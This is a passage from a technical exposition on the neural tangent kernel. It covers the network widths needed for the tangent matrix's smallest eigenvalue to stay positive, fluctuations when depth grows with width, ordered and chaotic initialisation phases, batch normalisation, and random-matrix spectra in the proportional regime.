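tr A_(k+1) = (2/m) Σ_r σ'(w_r·h_k(x_i)) σ'(w_r·h_k(x_j)) w_rᵀA_k w_r,

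where w_r is the weight vector of neuron r in the new layer. It appears both in the slopes and in the last factor. However, w_r is independent of A_k, so the *Hanson–Wright inequality* applies. For a standard Gaussian vector w and a fixed matrix A, with Frobenius norm ‖A‖_F and operator norm ‖A‖, it states that

P(|wᵀAw − tr A| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−c min(t²/‖A‖_F², t/‖A‖))

for some constant c > 0. The matrix A_k has operator norm of order 1/m and Frobenius norm at most of order 1/√m, so the last factor is close to tr A_k for all m neurons at once. It can therefore come out of the sum, and the rest is an average of slopes over independent neurons. Each layer multiplies the trace by approximately its slope average. A final application of the same inequality, with the output weights a in place of w, gives b_l(x_i)·b_l(x_j).

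### Widths when every layer must be wide

In their 2019 paper on deep networks, Du and colleagues avoid the backward recursion. The tangent matrix is a sum of matrices without negative eigenvalues, one for each layer of weights, so a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of any one of them also holds for the sum. They use the matrix for the last hidden layer's weights, whose backward factor involves only the slopes of that layer. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, for smooth activations this matrix lies within λ₀/4 of its mean in operator norm if the width is of order n²/λ₀², where λ₀ is now defined for this matrix alone. This width matches the one from the entrywise bound for one hidden layer, up to logarithms and a factor exponential in the depth.

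Arora and colleagues treated all layers of a ReLU network in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019). In the form that Nguyen and colleagues use, every entry of the tangent matrix lies within (L + 1)ε of its limit if the width of every hidden layer is of order ε^(−4) times a polynomial in L. Setting ε = λ₀/(2(L + 1)n) keeps the Frobenius norm of the error within λ₀/2, and so keeps the smallest eigenvalue at least λ₀/2. The width then grows like n⁴/λ₀⁴, compared with n²/λ₀² for one hidden layer.

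The fourth power comes from the sensitivity of the slopes. To keep a slope average within ε for every possible angle, the cosine must be accurate to order ε², and the plain 1/√m rate then requires a width of ε^(−4). This extra width is avoidable for a fixed pair of inputs. If two feature vectors h and h' are close together, each neuron's outputs on them differ by at most |w·(h − h')|, so the error in the squared distance between the new feature vectors is proportional to |h − h'|². The relative error in the angle is then small even when the angle is tiny, and the square root does not amplify it.

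Buchanan, Gilboa and Wright obtained a sharper rate in *Deep Networks and the Multiple Manifold Problem* (2021). Nguyen and colleagues expect that using this rate in the same calculation would reduce the required width from n⁴ to n². The n² width corresponds to entrywise errors of order 1/√m, as in a network with one hidden layer.

### One wide layer is enough

All these results make the whole tangent matrix, or one layer's part of it, close to a fixed matrix. Training only needs the smallest eigenvalue to be large enough, and much narrower networks can achieve this. Consider the weights that leave hidden layer k. Their part of the tangent matrix is the entrywise product of the feature Gram matrix of layer k and the Gram matrix of the backward vectors b_(k+1)(x_i). Schur's inequality for such products gives

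λ_min(K) ≥ λ_min(feature Gram matrix of layer k) × min_i |b_(k+1)(x_i)|².

The first factor requires at least n neurons in layer k, since otherwise the feature Gram matrix is singular. The second depends only on the lengths of the backward vectors, not on their inner products, which cause most of the difficulty in the full concentration proofs. Each length concentrates even in a narrow layer, and a union bound over the n inputs adds only a logarithm.

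Nguyen and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for ReLU networks of fixed depth, with hidden layers of widths m_1, …, m_(L−1) and random inputs of typical length √d. Suppose that some layer k satisfies

m_k ≥ C n log n log(n/δ)

for a suitable constant C. In the normalisation used here, with each layer's own width in place of m, the smallest eigenvalue of the random tangent matrix is then at least a constant times μ_r²d, where μ_r is the Hermite coefficient of ReLU for any chosen even r ≥ 2. It is also at most a constant times d. These are the same orders as for the infinite-width matrix. The wide layer can be anywhere in the network, and several narrow layers may come before or after it.

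The theorem places different demands on the layers before and after the wide one. Layers after it only need a width somewhat above log n, so that all n lengths stay close to their typical values. For the layers before it, the failure probability includes the term

n² exp(−c m_min / (n^(2/(r/2 − 0.1)) Π log m_l)),

where m_min is the smallest width before layer k, including the input dimension d, and the product runs over layers 1 to k − 2. The early layers must therefore be wider than a small power of n. With r = 8 this power is about n^0.51, and with r = 20 it is about n^0.20. The larger r allows much narrower layers but reduces μ_r² from 0.0009 to 0.00008, so the guaranteed eigenvalue is eleven times smaller.

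The early layers matter because they could bring the inputs too close together before the wide layer. As in their infinite-width theorem, Nguyen and colleagues assume that Lipschitz functions of a random input have Gaussian-type tails. The map from the input to an early layer's features is Lipschitz, so Lipschitz functions of those features also have Gaussian-type tails. The tail bound is weaker when the map has a larger Lipschitz constant, meaning that it can stretch distances more. The usual bound on this constant is the product of the weight matrices' operator norms. For layers of equal width, each scaled matrix has norm close to 2.8, so the product grows exponentially with depth. Nguyen and colleagues obtain a smaller bound on it by counting the patterns of active and inactive neurons the network can produce, and the logarithms in the condition come from this estimate.

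The assumption on the data also covers some realistic distributions. Lipschitz maps preserve it, so, as Nguyen and colleagues note, it holds for images from a generative adversarial network, which turns random noise into pictures. It does not cover an arbitrary fixed data set, and the lower bound would fail if two inputs were nearly identical.

The result also applies to the initialisations common in practice, which omit the explicit factors √(2/m) and instead give each weight a variance of 2 or 1 divided by the width of the layer below. With these initialisations, a layer's outgoing weights contribute to the tangent matrix in proportion to the layer's width. The widest layer's contribution dominates, so the lower and upper bounds have the same order when that layer has about n neurons.

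Even one layer of width n is not necessary, because the tangent matrix depends on many more parameters than there are neurons. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) surveys earlier bounds of this type, including a theorem of Bombari and colleagues. The theorem requires the product of the widths of the last two hidden layers to exceed n log⁸ n, and the width of the last to be at least a small power of n. Without the logarithmic factor, two layers of about √n neurons each would be enough, but for a million inputs log⁸ n is about 1.3 billion. The theorem therefore shows how the required width grows with n but does not give a usable width.

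### Linear width with a small failure probability

Banerjee and colleagues proved a linear-width result for smooth activations in *Neural Tangent Kernel at Initialization: Linear Width Suffices* (2023). According to Tsipory and colleagues, the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent matrix stays above a positive constant if the width is of order n log² n, except with probability of order 1/m. The result assumes that the mean feature matrix of the first hidden layer has a positive smallest eigenvalue λ₁, but it does not require random inputs, as the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues does.

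Tsipory and colleagues strengthen the probability. For networks of fixed depth whose hidden layers all have width at least of order

(n/λ₁) log(n/λ₁) log n,

they show that, in the normalisation with a factor 1/√m at each layer, the smallest eigenvalue is at least a constant times λ₁, except with probability at most

exp(−c m / ((n/λ₁) log(n/λ₁))).

Doubling the width m halves a failure probability of 1/m, but it squares one that decays exponentially in m. Tsipory and colleagues need this stronger guarantee because they study training with injected noise, where even very rare starting matrices can affect the expected error.

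The proof uses the output weights, whose contribution to the tangent matrix is the feature Gram matrix of the last hidden layer. It bounds this matrix by working up from the first layer, combining conditioning with the matrix Chernoff inequality.

1. Fix the layers below layer l. The outputs of one neuron on all n inputs form a vector, and the neuron's contribution to the feature Gram matrix is the product of this vector with its transpose. The length of the vector has no upper bound, but its tail is Gaussian, with a scale of order √n.
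2. As in the earlier argument for Gaussian output weights, leave out the largest neurons, here those whose vector is longer than t, where t² is of order n log(n/λ_l) and λ_l is the smallest eigenvalue of the conditional mean matrix.
3. Such long vectors are so rare that leaving them out lowers λ_l by at most half.
4. Each remaining contribution has operator norm at most t². Matrix Chernoff then keeps at least half of the remaining eigenvalue, so the result is at least λ_l/4 after division by the width. The width required is of order (t²/λ_l) log(nL/δ).

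Tsipory and colleagues also correct a small error in the earlier proof, in the estimate of how much the third step removes.

To move to the next layer, the proof needs a lower bound on λ_(l+1) in terms of the feature matrix just obtained. The Hermite expansion gives one, because its linear term is a constant times the feature Gram matrix of the layer below and no other term has a negative eigenvalue. For tanh, scaled so that features keep length 1, this constant is about 0.93, so the smallest eigenvalue of the new mean matrix is at least about 0.93 times that of the Gram matrix below. But the concentration step can reduce the bound by a factor of 4 at each layer, so the constants worsen exponentially with depth. Tsipory and colleagues assume a fixed depth, so their result does not show this dependence.

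The table compares the requirements for 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.01. It sets all the smallest eigenvalues to 1 and omits constants and factors that depend on depth, so only the relative sizes are meaningful.

| Result | Layers that must be wide | Order of the width | Value for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | all | n⁴/λ₀⁴ | 1 trillion |
| Du and colleagues | all | n²/λ₀² | 1 million |
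| Nguyen and colleagues | one | n log n log(n/δ) | 80,000 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | all | n log² n | 48,000 |
| Tsipory and colleagues | all | (n/λ₁) log(n/λ₁) log n | 48,000 |

### All possible inputs at once

A bound for n fixed inputs does not cover inputs outside the data set. Some generalisation bounds compare a trained network's predictions on new inputs with those of its infinite-width limit, which requires the tangent kernel to be close to its limit for every pair of inputs at once. A union bound over all pairs is impossible because there are infinitely many.

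A *covering argument* reduces the problem to a net, which is a finite set of points such that every unit vector lies within a small distance of one of them. For a distance of 1/m, a net in dimension d needs at most (3m)^d points. A union bound controls the difference between the random kernel and its limit for all pairs of points in the net. Replacing each input in any other pair with the nearest point of the net changes both the random kernel and its limit very little.

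The size of the net enters the bound only through its logarithm, which is far smaller. With d = 100 and a width of one million, there are about 10^1,295 pairs of net points, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 3,000. In effect, d log m replaces the log n in the bound for fixed inputs.

Zhou and colleagues carry this out for networks whose activation is bounded and has bounded first and second derivatives, such as tanh. With high probability, the part of the tangent kernel that belongs to any one hidden layer of weights differs from its limit by at most

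C^L √(d log² m / m)

for all pairs of unit inputs and all hidden layers at once, where C depends on the activation. The width must be at least of order C^L d log(m/δ). Smoothness makes the last step of the covering argument work. If an input moves by a distance s, the slope at any neuron changes by at most a constant times s√m, because the weight vectors have length of order √m. Moving to a net point at distance 1/m therefore changes every slope by at most order 1/√m, which is no larger than the random error.

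For d = 100 and m = 1,000,000, the square root is about 0.14. For 1,000 fixed inputs and δ = 0.01, the corresponding quantity, √(log(n²/δ)/m), is about 0.004. The bound over the whole sphere is therefore about 30 times looser here, ignoring constants. It is also an inefficient way to keep the smallest eigenvalue positive, because it bounds individual entries and the width would again have to grow like n²/λ₀².

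The slope of ReLU jumps, so a small movement of the input can change it from 0 to 1 at some neurons. Zhou and colleagues compare their rate with the uniform bound for deep ReLU networks that Xu and Zhu proved in *Overparametrized Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2024). That bound is of order

C^L m^(−1/6) + √(dL log m / m),

and it requires a width of order d² exp(L²). A tenfold improvement in the first term takes a million times the width, compared with about a hundred times for a 1/√m rate. The depth condition is also severe, since exp(L²) is already about 9 million at L = 4. The exponent 1/6 is only an upper bound on the error, and a pair of fixed inputs at a moderate angle concentrates much faster.

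Zhou and colleagues prove the uniform bound for ordinary Gaussian weights, but the networks they train, like Zhu's, have a last hidden layer of duplicated neurons with opposite output weights. The derivatives backpropagated through the two copies cancel, so the gradients with respect to all earlier layers are exactly zero at the start. If the output weights are fixed, the initial tangent matrix then contains only the last hidden layer's part, however deep the network is.

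### Residual and convolutional networks

The exponential factor in the depth comes from multiplying one amplification factor per layer, and a different architecture can avoid it. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to the previous features instead of replacing them. Du and colleagues study the form

h_l(x) = h_(l−1)(x) + (c/(L√m)) σ(W_l h_(l−1)(x)),

with a small constant c. Because of the factor 1/L, a layer amplifies an inherited error by at most about 1 + C/L for some constant C. Over L layers the total amplification is at most e^C, which does not grow with depth.

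This changes the width at which Du and colleagues can prove that gradient descent reaches zero training error. Apart from factors that depend on the data, that width is of order n⁴ times an exponential in L for fully connected networks, but of order n⁴L² for residual ones. *Towards an Understanding of Residual Networks Using Neural Tangent Hierarchy (NTH)* (Li, Luo and Yip, 2020) reduces the width for residual networks to order n³L² by tracking how the tangent matrix changes during training. For convolutional residual networks, which apply the same weights to many patches of an image, Du and colleagues prove a width that is polynomial in n, L and the number of patches.

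## What goes wrong when depth grows with width

The usual bounds for deep networks apply when the width m grows and the depth L stays fixed. If L grows in proportion to m instead, the tangent Gram matrix stays random however wide the network becomes. Greater depth also makes the activations of different inputs more alike, so the mean feature matrix approaches rank one. The random fluctuations vanish when the width is much larger than the depth, but this second effect remains even in an infinitely wide network.

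### Fluctuations that multiply

Take a ReLU network with variance-preserving Gaussian weights, h_l = √(2/m) σ(W_l h_(l−1)), and follow the feature vector of a single input of length 1. For fixed h_(l−1), neuron r of layer l receives |h_(l−1)| z_r, where the z_r are independent standard Gaussians. ReLU satisfies σ(cz) = cσ(z) for c > 0, so

|h_l|² = |h_(l−1)|² F_l, with F_l = (1/m) Σ_r 2 max(z_r, 0)².

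Each term 2 max(z_r, 0)² has mean 1. Its second moment is 4 × 3/2 = 6, because E z⁴ = 3 and ReLU keeps only the positive half, so its variance is 5. The factor F_l therefore has mean 1 and variance 5/m. Its distribution does not depend on the earlier weights, so the factors of different layers are independent. After L layers the mean of |h_L|² is still 1, and its second moment is

E |h_L|⁴ = (1 + 5/m)^L.

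For L = 10 and m = 1,000, (1 + 5/m)^L is about 1.05, so the standard deviation is about 23% of the mean. For L = m = 100, it is about 131, and the standard deviation is more than eleven times the mean. Widening the network does not help if the depth grows in proportion, because (1 + 5/m)^L then tends to the constant e^(5L/m).

Such a large second moment comes from a few networks with very large signals. *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) proves that the logarithm of the squared length is approximately Gaussian, with mean −β/2 and variance β, where β is 5 times the sum of 1/m_l over the layer widths m_l. At L = m = 100, β is 5, so the median squared length is about e^(−2.5) = 0.08, and only about 13% of networks exceed the mean of 1. The weights need not be Gaussian, because the shape of their distribution affects the result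 only through a small term from the first layer.

A bottleneck also adds more to the sum in β than a wide layer does. One layer of 10 neurons adds as much as 100 layers of 1,000 neurons.

The order of the limits also matters. The squared length tends to 1 as the width grows at fixed depth. If the depth grows at fixed width instead, it tends to 0 because the logarithm of each factor has a negative mean.

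### From one signal to the tangent matrix

A diagonal entry of the tangent matrix is a sum over the layers of weights:

K(x, x) = Σ_l |h_(l−1)(x)|² |b_l(x)|²,

where b_l(x) is the backward vector of layer l. Each term is a product with one random factor per hidden layer. The factors below layer l come from the forward pass and the others from the backward pass.

In their 2019 paper on finite depth and width, Hanin and Nica showed that the normalised second moment E K(x, x)²/(E K(x, x))² scales as exp(5L/m), up to universal constant factors. They also computed the mean of K(x, x) exactly at every width. In a deep and wide ReLU network, the mean of K(x, x) therefore matches the infinite-width prediction, but when L/m is large, a typical draw is far from that mean.

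The constant factors leave a gap at the other end. A deterministic entry has a normalised second moment of exactly 1. If the theorem only places this moment between, say, half and twice exp(5L/m), it does not show that the variance vanishes when L/m is small. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, closed this gap by computing the limit exactly. With τ = L/m held fixed as both grow, and an input dimension much smaller than the width, the normalised second moment tends to

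e^(5τ)/(2τ) − (e^(5τ) − e^τ)/(8τ²).

For small τ this expands to 1 + 11τ/3, so the variance vanishes as L/m tends to 0 but is positive for every fixed positive L/m.

The coefficient 11/3 is smaller than the 5 for a single signal because the entry averages over layers. The terms for any two layers of weights contain the same random factors outside the stretch of network between those layers. Within that stretch, one term contains forward factors and the other backward factors, and these have a covariance of only 1/m instead of 5/m. Averaging over all pairs of layers gives 11/3. Most of the randomness therefore remains, even though the entry is a sum of L terms.

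| L/m | Second moment of the squared feature length | Normalised second moment of K(x, x) | Standard deviation of K(x, x) relative to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 1.45 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 12.2 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 148 | 56 | 7.4 |

A relative standard deviation of ε therefore requires a width of about 3.7L/ε². This width grows linearly with depth, so the general fixed-depth bounds, which have factors exponential in L, are far too loose for this entry. A network with 10 layers still needs about 3,700 neurons per layer for a relative standard deviation of 10%.

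Seleznova and Kutyniok checked their formulas against 500 random networks for each configuration, with widths of 100, 200 and 500, and found close agreement. For off-diagonal entries, they prove only that the normalised second moment is at most 16 times the diagonal one. They point out that this bound is too loose to show that the matrix is nearly deterministic, but in their experiments the two moments differed only slightly.

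Part of this randomness may be harmless. If deep layers multiply the signals of all inputs by nearly the same factor, they rescale the whole matrix, and choosing a learning rate separately for each network can compensate. But proofs that compare K with a fixed mean matrix do not allow for this rescaling, so they fail once L/m is of order 1. Hanin and Nica also found that the average change of K(x, x) during the first training step involves an exponential in 5L/m, so a matrix that starts out random may not stay fixed either.

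### Corrections in powers of 1/m

The same ratio controls other activations. Hanin (2022), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, derives recursions for random networks with a broad class of activations. Let v_l be the variance, over the random weights, of the average squared activation in layer l, multiplied by the weight-variance constant. Then

v_(l+1) = T/m + χ² v_l, up to terms of order 1/m².

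T is the variance that a single neuron contributes, which is 5 for the ReLU network above. χ is the factor by which one layer multiplies a small change in the squared signal. If χ is below 1, fluctuations from earlier layers shrink and v_l stays of order 1/m. If χ = 1, they add up to LT/m. For activations like tanh, with suitably chosen weights, Hanin proves that fluctuations relative to the signal grow like L/m, and so does the variance of the gradient with respect to a first-layer weight. Hanin therefore calls L/m the effective depth of the network.

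For moderate L/m, it is possible to correct the infinite-width theory instead of abandoning it. The mean of a tangent entry has an expansion

E K_ij = (infinite-width value) + C_ij/m + terms of order 1/m² and smaller.

Computing C_ij by hand is laborious because it depends on how activations and gradients fluctuate together in every earlier layer. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2026) adapts Feynman diagrams from particle physics to this calculation. Each diagram stands for one term of the expansion, and fixed rules convert its lines and vertices into Gaussian averages and powers of 1/m. Five diagrams give the recursion for C_ij from one layer to the next.

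Guillen and colleagues solved the recursions numerically for networks with GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. They compared the predictions for an off-diagonal tangent entry at the fourth layer with its average over 100,000 sampled networks. The corrected prediction was close to the sampled average from a width of about 20, where the infinite-width prediction was visibly wrong. Off-diagonal means also need corrections for ReLU and other activations with σ(cz) = cσ(z), but Guillen and colleagues proved that the diagonal mean needs none at any order, which agrees with Hanin and Nica's exact mean.

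This accuracy depends on the network being shallow. Hanin points out that a term of order 1/m^k often has a coefficient that grows like L^k, so the expansion is effectively in powers of L/m. In the test at the fourth layer with 20 neurons, L/m is 0.2. At L = m, keeping only the first correction to the normalised second moment of K(x, x) would give 1 + 11/3, or about 4.7, but the exact limit is 56.

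### Inputs that align with depth

Even without any fluctuations, depth makes the feature vectors of different inputs more alike. Written in terms of the cosine ρ of the angle θ between two feature vectors, the recursion for infinitely wide, variance-preserving ReLU layers is the correlation map

ρ' = (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ))/π.

In the infinite-width limit, each ReLU layer increases the cosine similarity between two inputs whenever it is below 1, and the similarity approaches 1 with depth. If the angle θ between the inputs is small, the angle θ' after one layer satisfies θ'² ≈ θ²(1 − 2θ/(3π)), so each layer adds about 1/(3π) to 1/θ. For large l, the angle after l layers is close to 3π/l, whatever it was at the start. Two inputs at 60 degrees are at about 26 degrees after 10 layers, 5 degrees after 100 and half a degree after 1,000.

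Once all cosines are close to 1, the mean feature matrix is close to the all-ones matrix, which has rank one. For two inputs, the smallest eigenvalue of the mean feature matrix is 1 − cos θ, which falls from 0.5 to about 0.10 after 10 layers and 0.0035 after 100.

Finite width speeds up the alignment. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, found that for small angles and wide layers, the typical change over one layer is

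ln sin² θ' ≈ ln sin² θ − 2θ/(3π) − 2/m.

The infinite-width theory contains only the term 2θ/(3π), which shrinks with the angle. At finite width, the constant term 2/m eventually dominates, so the angle decays exponentially, like e^(−L/m), instead of like 1/L. The two terms are equal at θ = 3π/m, an angle the infinite-width rule reaches after roughly m layers. If depth is treated as continuous, the typical angle is smaller than the infinite-width prediction by a factor of (e^(L/m) − 1)/(L/m), which is 1.7 when the depth equals the width and 29 when it is five times the width.

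The angle θ is also random. When it is small, each layer adds a variance of about 8/m to ln sin² θ, whereas the infinite-width theory predicts no variance. Jakub and Nica sampled 5,000 networks of width 256, with an initial angle of 0.1 radians. After 30 layers, a statistical test could not distinguish the sampled angles from the distribution predicted for finite width.

They also used the predicted final angle to screen architectures before training. Among 45 architectures, each trained ten times for one epoch on three image data sets, those with smaller predicted angles tended to have lower test accuracy. The networks differed in both depth and width, so this correlation does not establish that the angle alone caused the difference.

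### The tangent matrix stays invertible but loses information

The mean tangent matrix behaves differently from the mean feature matrix because it sums contributions from every layer. St-Arnaud and colleagues prove that, for distinct inputs on the unit sphere, the infinite-width ReLU tangent matrix divided by its diagonal value tends to a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 1/4 everywhere else as the depth L grows. The error shrinks like 1/L.

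The value 1/4 follows from the recursion T_l = T_(l−1) S_l + M_l for an off-diagonal entry. The angle θ is about 3π/l, so the slope average S_l = 1 − θ/π is about 1 − 3/l, and M_l is about 1. Substituting T_l ≈ cl into the recursion gives c = −3c + 1 to leading order, so c = 1/4. On the diagonal, the slope average is exactly 1, so the entry grows like l.

The smallest eigenvalue of the limit is 3/4 for any number of inputs, so a deep network of sufficient width remains trainable. But a new input also has a normalised kernel value of 1/4 with every training input. If the network starts with output zero, training to zero error in the lazy regime gives the prediction

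(y_1 + … + y_n)/(n + 3)

at every new input, where the y_i are the training labels. This is almost their average, and it no longer depends on the new input.

St-Arnaud and colleagues argue that this loss is avoidable if depth and training time scale with the data. Let ρ be the cosine between two training inputs after the first layer of the correlation map. The limit becomes accurate only when the depth L is much larger than 1/√(1 − ρ), which is about 81 layers if the angle between the inputs after that first layer is 1 degree. In a fixed dimension, more data brings some inputs closer together, so the network can be deeper without its predictions becoming constant. Close inputs also make the smallest eigenvalue of the normalised matrix, λ_min, small, so training must stop well before time 1/λ_min to keep predictions stable.

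The theorem guarantees that predictions can still depend on the input, but it does not guarantee that they are accurate, and its bound on the size of the predictions still grows with n. It also assumes that the width is much larger than the depth, so it does not cover the random fluctuations.

### Ordered and chaotic phases

How quickly inputs align depends on the variance of the weights. Suppose that each weight has variance σ_w²/m and each bias variance σ_b². At infinite width, a layer then maps the cosine between two inputs to a new cosine, and equal inputs stay equal, so 1 is a fixed point. Near this point, each layer multiplies the gap 1 − ρ by

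χ_⊥ = σ_w² E[σ'(z)²],

where z has the Gaussian distribution of a neuron's input. The same number determines how fast squared gradients change as they pass backwards through the network.

- In the *ordered phase*, χ_⊥ is below 1. Different inputs align exponentially fast, and gradients shrink with depth.
- In the *chaotic phase*, χ_⊥ is above 1. Gradients grow with depth. With tanh, nearby inputs move apart until all pairs have nearly the same cosine, below 1.
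- At the *edge of chaos*, or critical initialisation, χ_⊥ equals 1 and neither change is exponential.

For ReLU, half the slopes are 1, so χ_⊥ = σ_w²/2 and the variance-preserving choice σ_w² = 2 is critical. ReLU has no true chaotic separation of inputs. Without biases, changing σ_w² only rescales the activations, so the cosines follow the same map in every phase.

Seleznova and Kutyniok prove that when L/m stays fixed, the diagonal of the ReLU tangent matrix becomes deterministic in the ordered phase but stays random at the edge of chaos and in the chaotic phase. Their proof assumes that biases start at zero and are trained. The result depends on these biases, because rescaling all the weights only multiplies every weight gradient by a constant and leaves the relative fluctuations unchanged. In the ordered phase, the total contribution of the weights shrinks exponentially with depth, while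 the gradients with respect to the last few layers' biases remain. Only a few layers then contribute, so fluctuations accumulate over little depth.

This kind of concentration is of little use for training because the mean that the matrix concentrates around is close to rank one. By the last few layers, the features of different inputs have aligned, so the bias gradients of all inputs are nearly equal. In Seleznova and Kutyniok's experiments, the ratio of off-diagonal to diagonal means rose quickly towards 1 in the ordered phase.

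Critical weights also avoid exponential growth or decay at finite width. Guillen and colleagues prove that if the feature matrix is critical at infinite width, then so are all joint statistics of the activations and the tangent matrix, to every order in 1/m. In their simulations of ReLU networks with 200 neurons per layer, the average tangent entries grew linearly over 30 layers at σ_w² = 2, grew exponentially at larger values and decayed exponentially at smaller ones. Critical networks can still have fluctuations of order L/m.

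Convolutional networks show a similar pattern. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, sampled tanh networks with 2 to 32 convolutional layers and 16 to 256 channels per layer, using 1,000 initialisations for each of 16 images. The relative variance of the diagonal entries of the tangent kernel grew with the ratio of depth to channels at critical and chaotic initialisation but stayed small in the ordered phase. At critical initialisation, the curves for different channel counts nearly coincided once the networks were large enough, as they would if only the ratio mattered. In the chaotic phase, the curves stayed apart, unlike those of fully connected networks.

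Matveev and colleagues also trained these networks to classify images as airplanes or frogs. In the ordered phase, the deepest networks did not train, although their initial tangent matrices varied little. In the chaotic phase, deep fully connected networks reached the target training error but fell to chance accuracy on test images. The convolutional networks stayed near 90% test accuracy except at the largest depth-to-width ratios, so the fully connected theory does not apply to them unchanged.

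### Batch normalisation and residual connections

*Batch normalisation* rescales the values at each neuron using their spread over a batch of inputs. Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2020), in *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks*, study a version that divides each neuron's values by their root mean square. For the m × N matrix H of a layer's values on N inputs, let A = HHᵀ/N. They measure the number of directions in H by

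r(H) = (tr A)²/‖A‖_F²,

which never exceeds the rank. Normalisation sets every diagonal entry of A to 1, so r(H) = m²/‖A‖_F². It can be close to 1 only if nearly all neurons respond to the batch in the same way, up to sign.

Daneshmand and colleagues prove that in linear networks with batch normalisation, the average of r(H) over infinitely many layers is at least of order √m. The theorem requires inputs of full rank, a weak random branch in each layer and further technical conditions. Simulations show the same growth under broader conditions, and ReLU networks also keep a high rank. The result rules out collapse to rank one. It does not guarantee that a deep layer's feature Gram matrix is nonsingular, because a rank of order √m can be far below the number of inputs.

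ReLU networks with 128 neurons per layer and up to 32 layers were trained on Fashion-MNIST, a data set of clothing images. Without batch normalisation, the networks lost rank with depth, and those with more than 10 layers learned almost nothing within 75 epochs. With batch normalisation, the rank stayed high and training accuracy fell only slightly. The networks without it collapsed much faster than the variance-preserving ReLU map predicts, which suggests that their weights were in the ordered phase.

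Daneshmand and colleagues also changed the rank directly. An initialisation designed to reduce the rank made networks with batch normalisation hard to train, and a preliminary training stage that raised the rank made very deep plain networks trainable. These interventions are stronger evidence than the correlation with depth, although each also changes other properties of the weights.

Residual connections help only if the random branch is weak enough. Daneshmand and colleagues study a linear residual network in which each layer multiplies the signal by I + γW_l, where W_l is Gaussian and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. They show that, after normalisation, the network still collapses to rank one as the depth L tends to infinity. An infinitely wide linear network preserves all cosines, so this collapse comes entirely from finite-width fluctuations. Without normalisation, avoiding it requires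 the branch to shrink with depth, for example with γ of order 1/L.

The same scaling limits the fluctuations in length. Consider a linear layer

h_l = h_(l−1) + (γ/√m) W_l h_(l−1)

with standard Gaussian entries in W_l. It multiplies the squared length by a random factor with variance (4γ² + 2γ⁴)/m. With constant γ, these variances accumulate over the layers, as they do in a plain network. With γ = 1/√L, they add up to only about 4/m, whatever the depth. Matveev and colleagues summarise earlier theorems for suitably scaled residual networks, in which the limits of large depth and large width give the same result in either order.

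The infinite-width theory fails sooner in recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) finds that in linear recurrent networks it breaks down when the number of steps is of order √m. For a width of m = 10,000, this is about 100 steps, ignoring constants, whereas a feedforward network of that width reaches L/m = 1 only after 10,000 layers.

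## The spectrum when width and number of inputs grow together

In what random matrix theorists call the *proportional regime*, the number of inputs n grows in proportion to the width m. The Gram matrix then no longer approaches its mean in operator norm, even in a network with one hidden layer. However, the distribution of its eigenvalues and the error of a regression on the random features still become predictable.

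### A mean matrix equal to the identity

If the activation is linear, σ(z) = z, and the n inputs are orthonormal, which requires input dimension d ≥ n, then the values w_r·x_i are independent standard Gaussians. The mean of the feature Gram matrix G is then the identity matrix I.

Each entry of G is close to its mean, with a standard deviation of 1/√m off the diagonal and √(2/m) on it. But G has n² entries, and the expected squared Frobenius norm of G − I is n(n + 1)/m. This squared norm is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of G − I, so the average squared eigenvalue is about n/m. At m = 4n, the eigenvalues of G therefore differ from 1 by about 0.5 in root mean square, however large the network is, and the operator norm of G − I is at least about 0.5.

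The *Marchenko–Pastur law* gives the whole distribution. For c = n/m at most 1, the eigenvalues of G have the limiting density

√((x₊ − x)(x − x₋)) / (2πcx), for x between x₋ = (1 − √c)² and x₊ = (1 + √c)².

In this Gaussian example, the smallest and largest eigenvalues also converge to the two ends of the interval.

| m/n | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Operator norm of G − I |
|---|---|---|---|
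| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 1.56 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.02 |

At m = 4n, Weyl's inequality gives a lower bound of only 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 on the smallest eigenvalue. In a large network, however, the smallest eigenvalue is near 0.25 in almost every draw. A Gram matrix can therefore be far from its mean and still be well away from singular. Keeping the smallest eigenvalue above 1/2 takes about 11.7n neurons. With fewer neurons than inputs, a fraction 1 − m/n of the eigenvalues is exactly zero.

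### What still concentrates

Liao and Mahoney (2025) note in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* that the matrix itself does not concentrate in the proportional regime, but single numbers computed from it often do. In the example, the average eigenvalue of G is an average of mn independent squared Gaussians, so its standard deviation is √(2/(mn)), or 0.0007 for n = 1,000 and m = 4,000. The average squared eigenvalue also concentrates, but around 1 + n/m = 1.25 rather than 1, its value for the mean matrix.

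Ridge regression on random features depends on G through numbers of this kind. Suppose that training changes only the output weights a and minimises

|y − f|² + γ|a|²,

where y is the vector of labels, f is the vector of outputs and γ > 0 is a penalty on large weights. At the minimum, y − f = γQy, where

Q = (G + γI)^(−1)

is the *resolvent* of G. The mean squared training error is therefore γ²yᵀQ²y/n.

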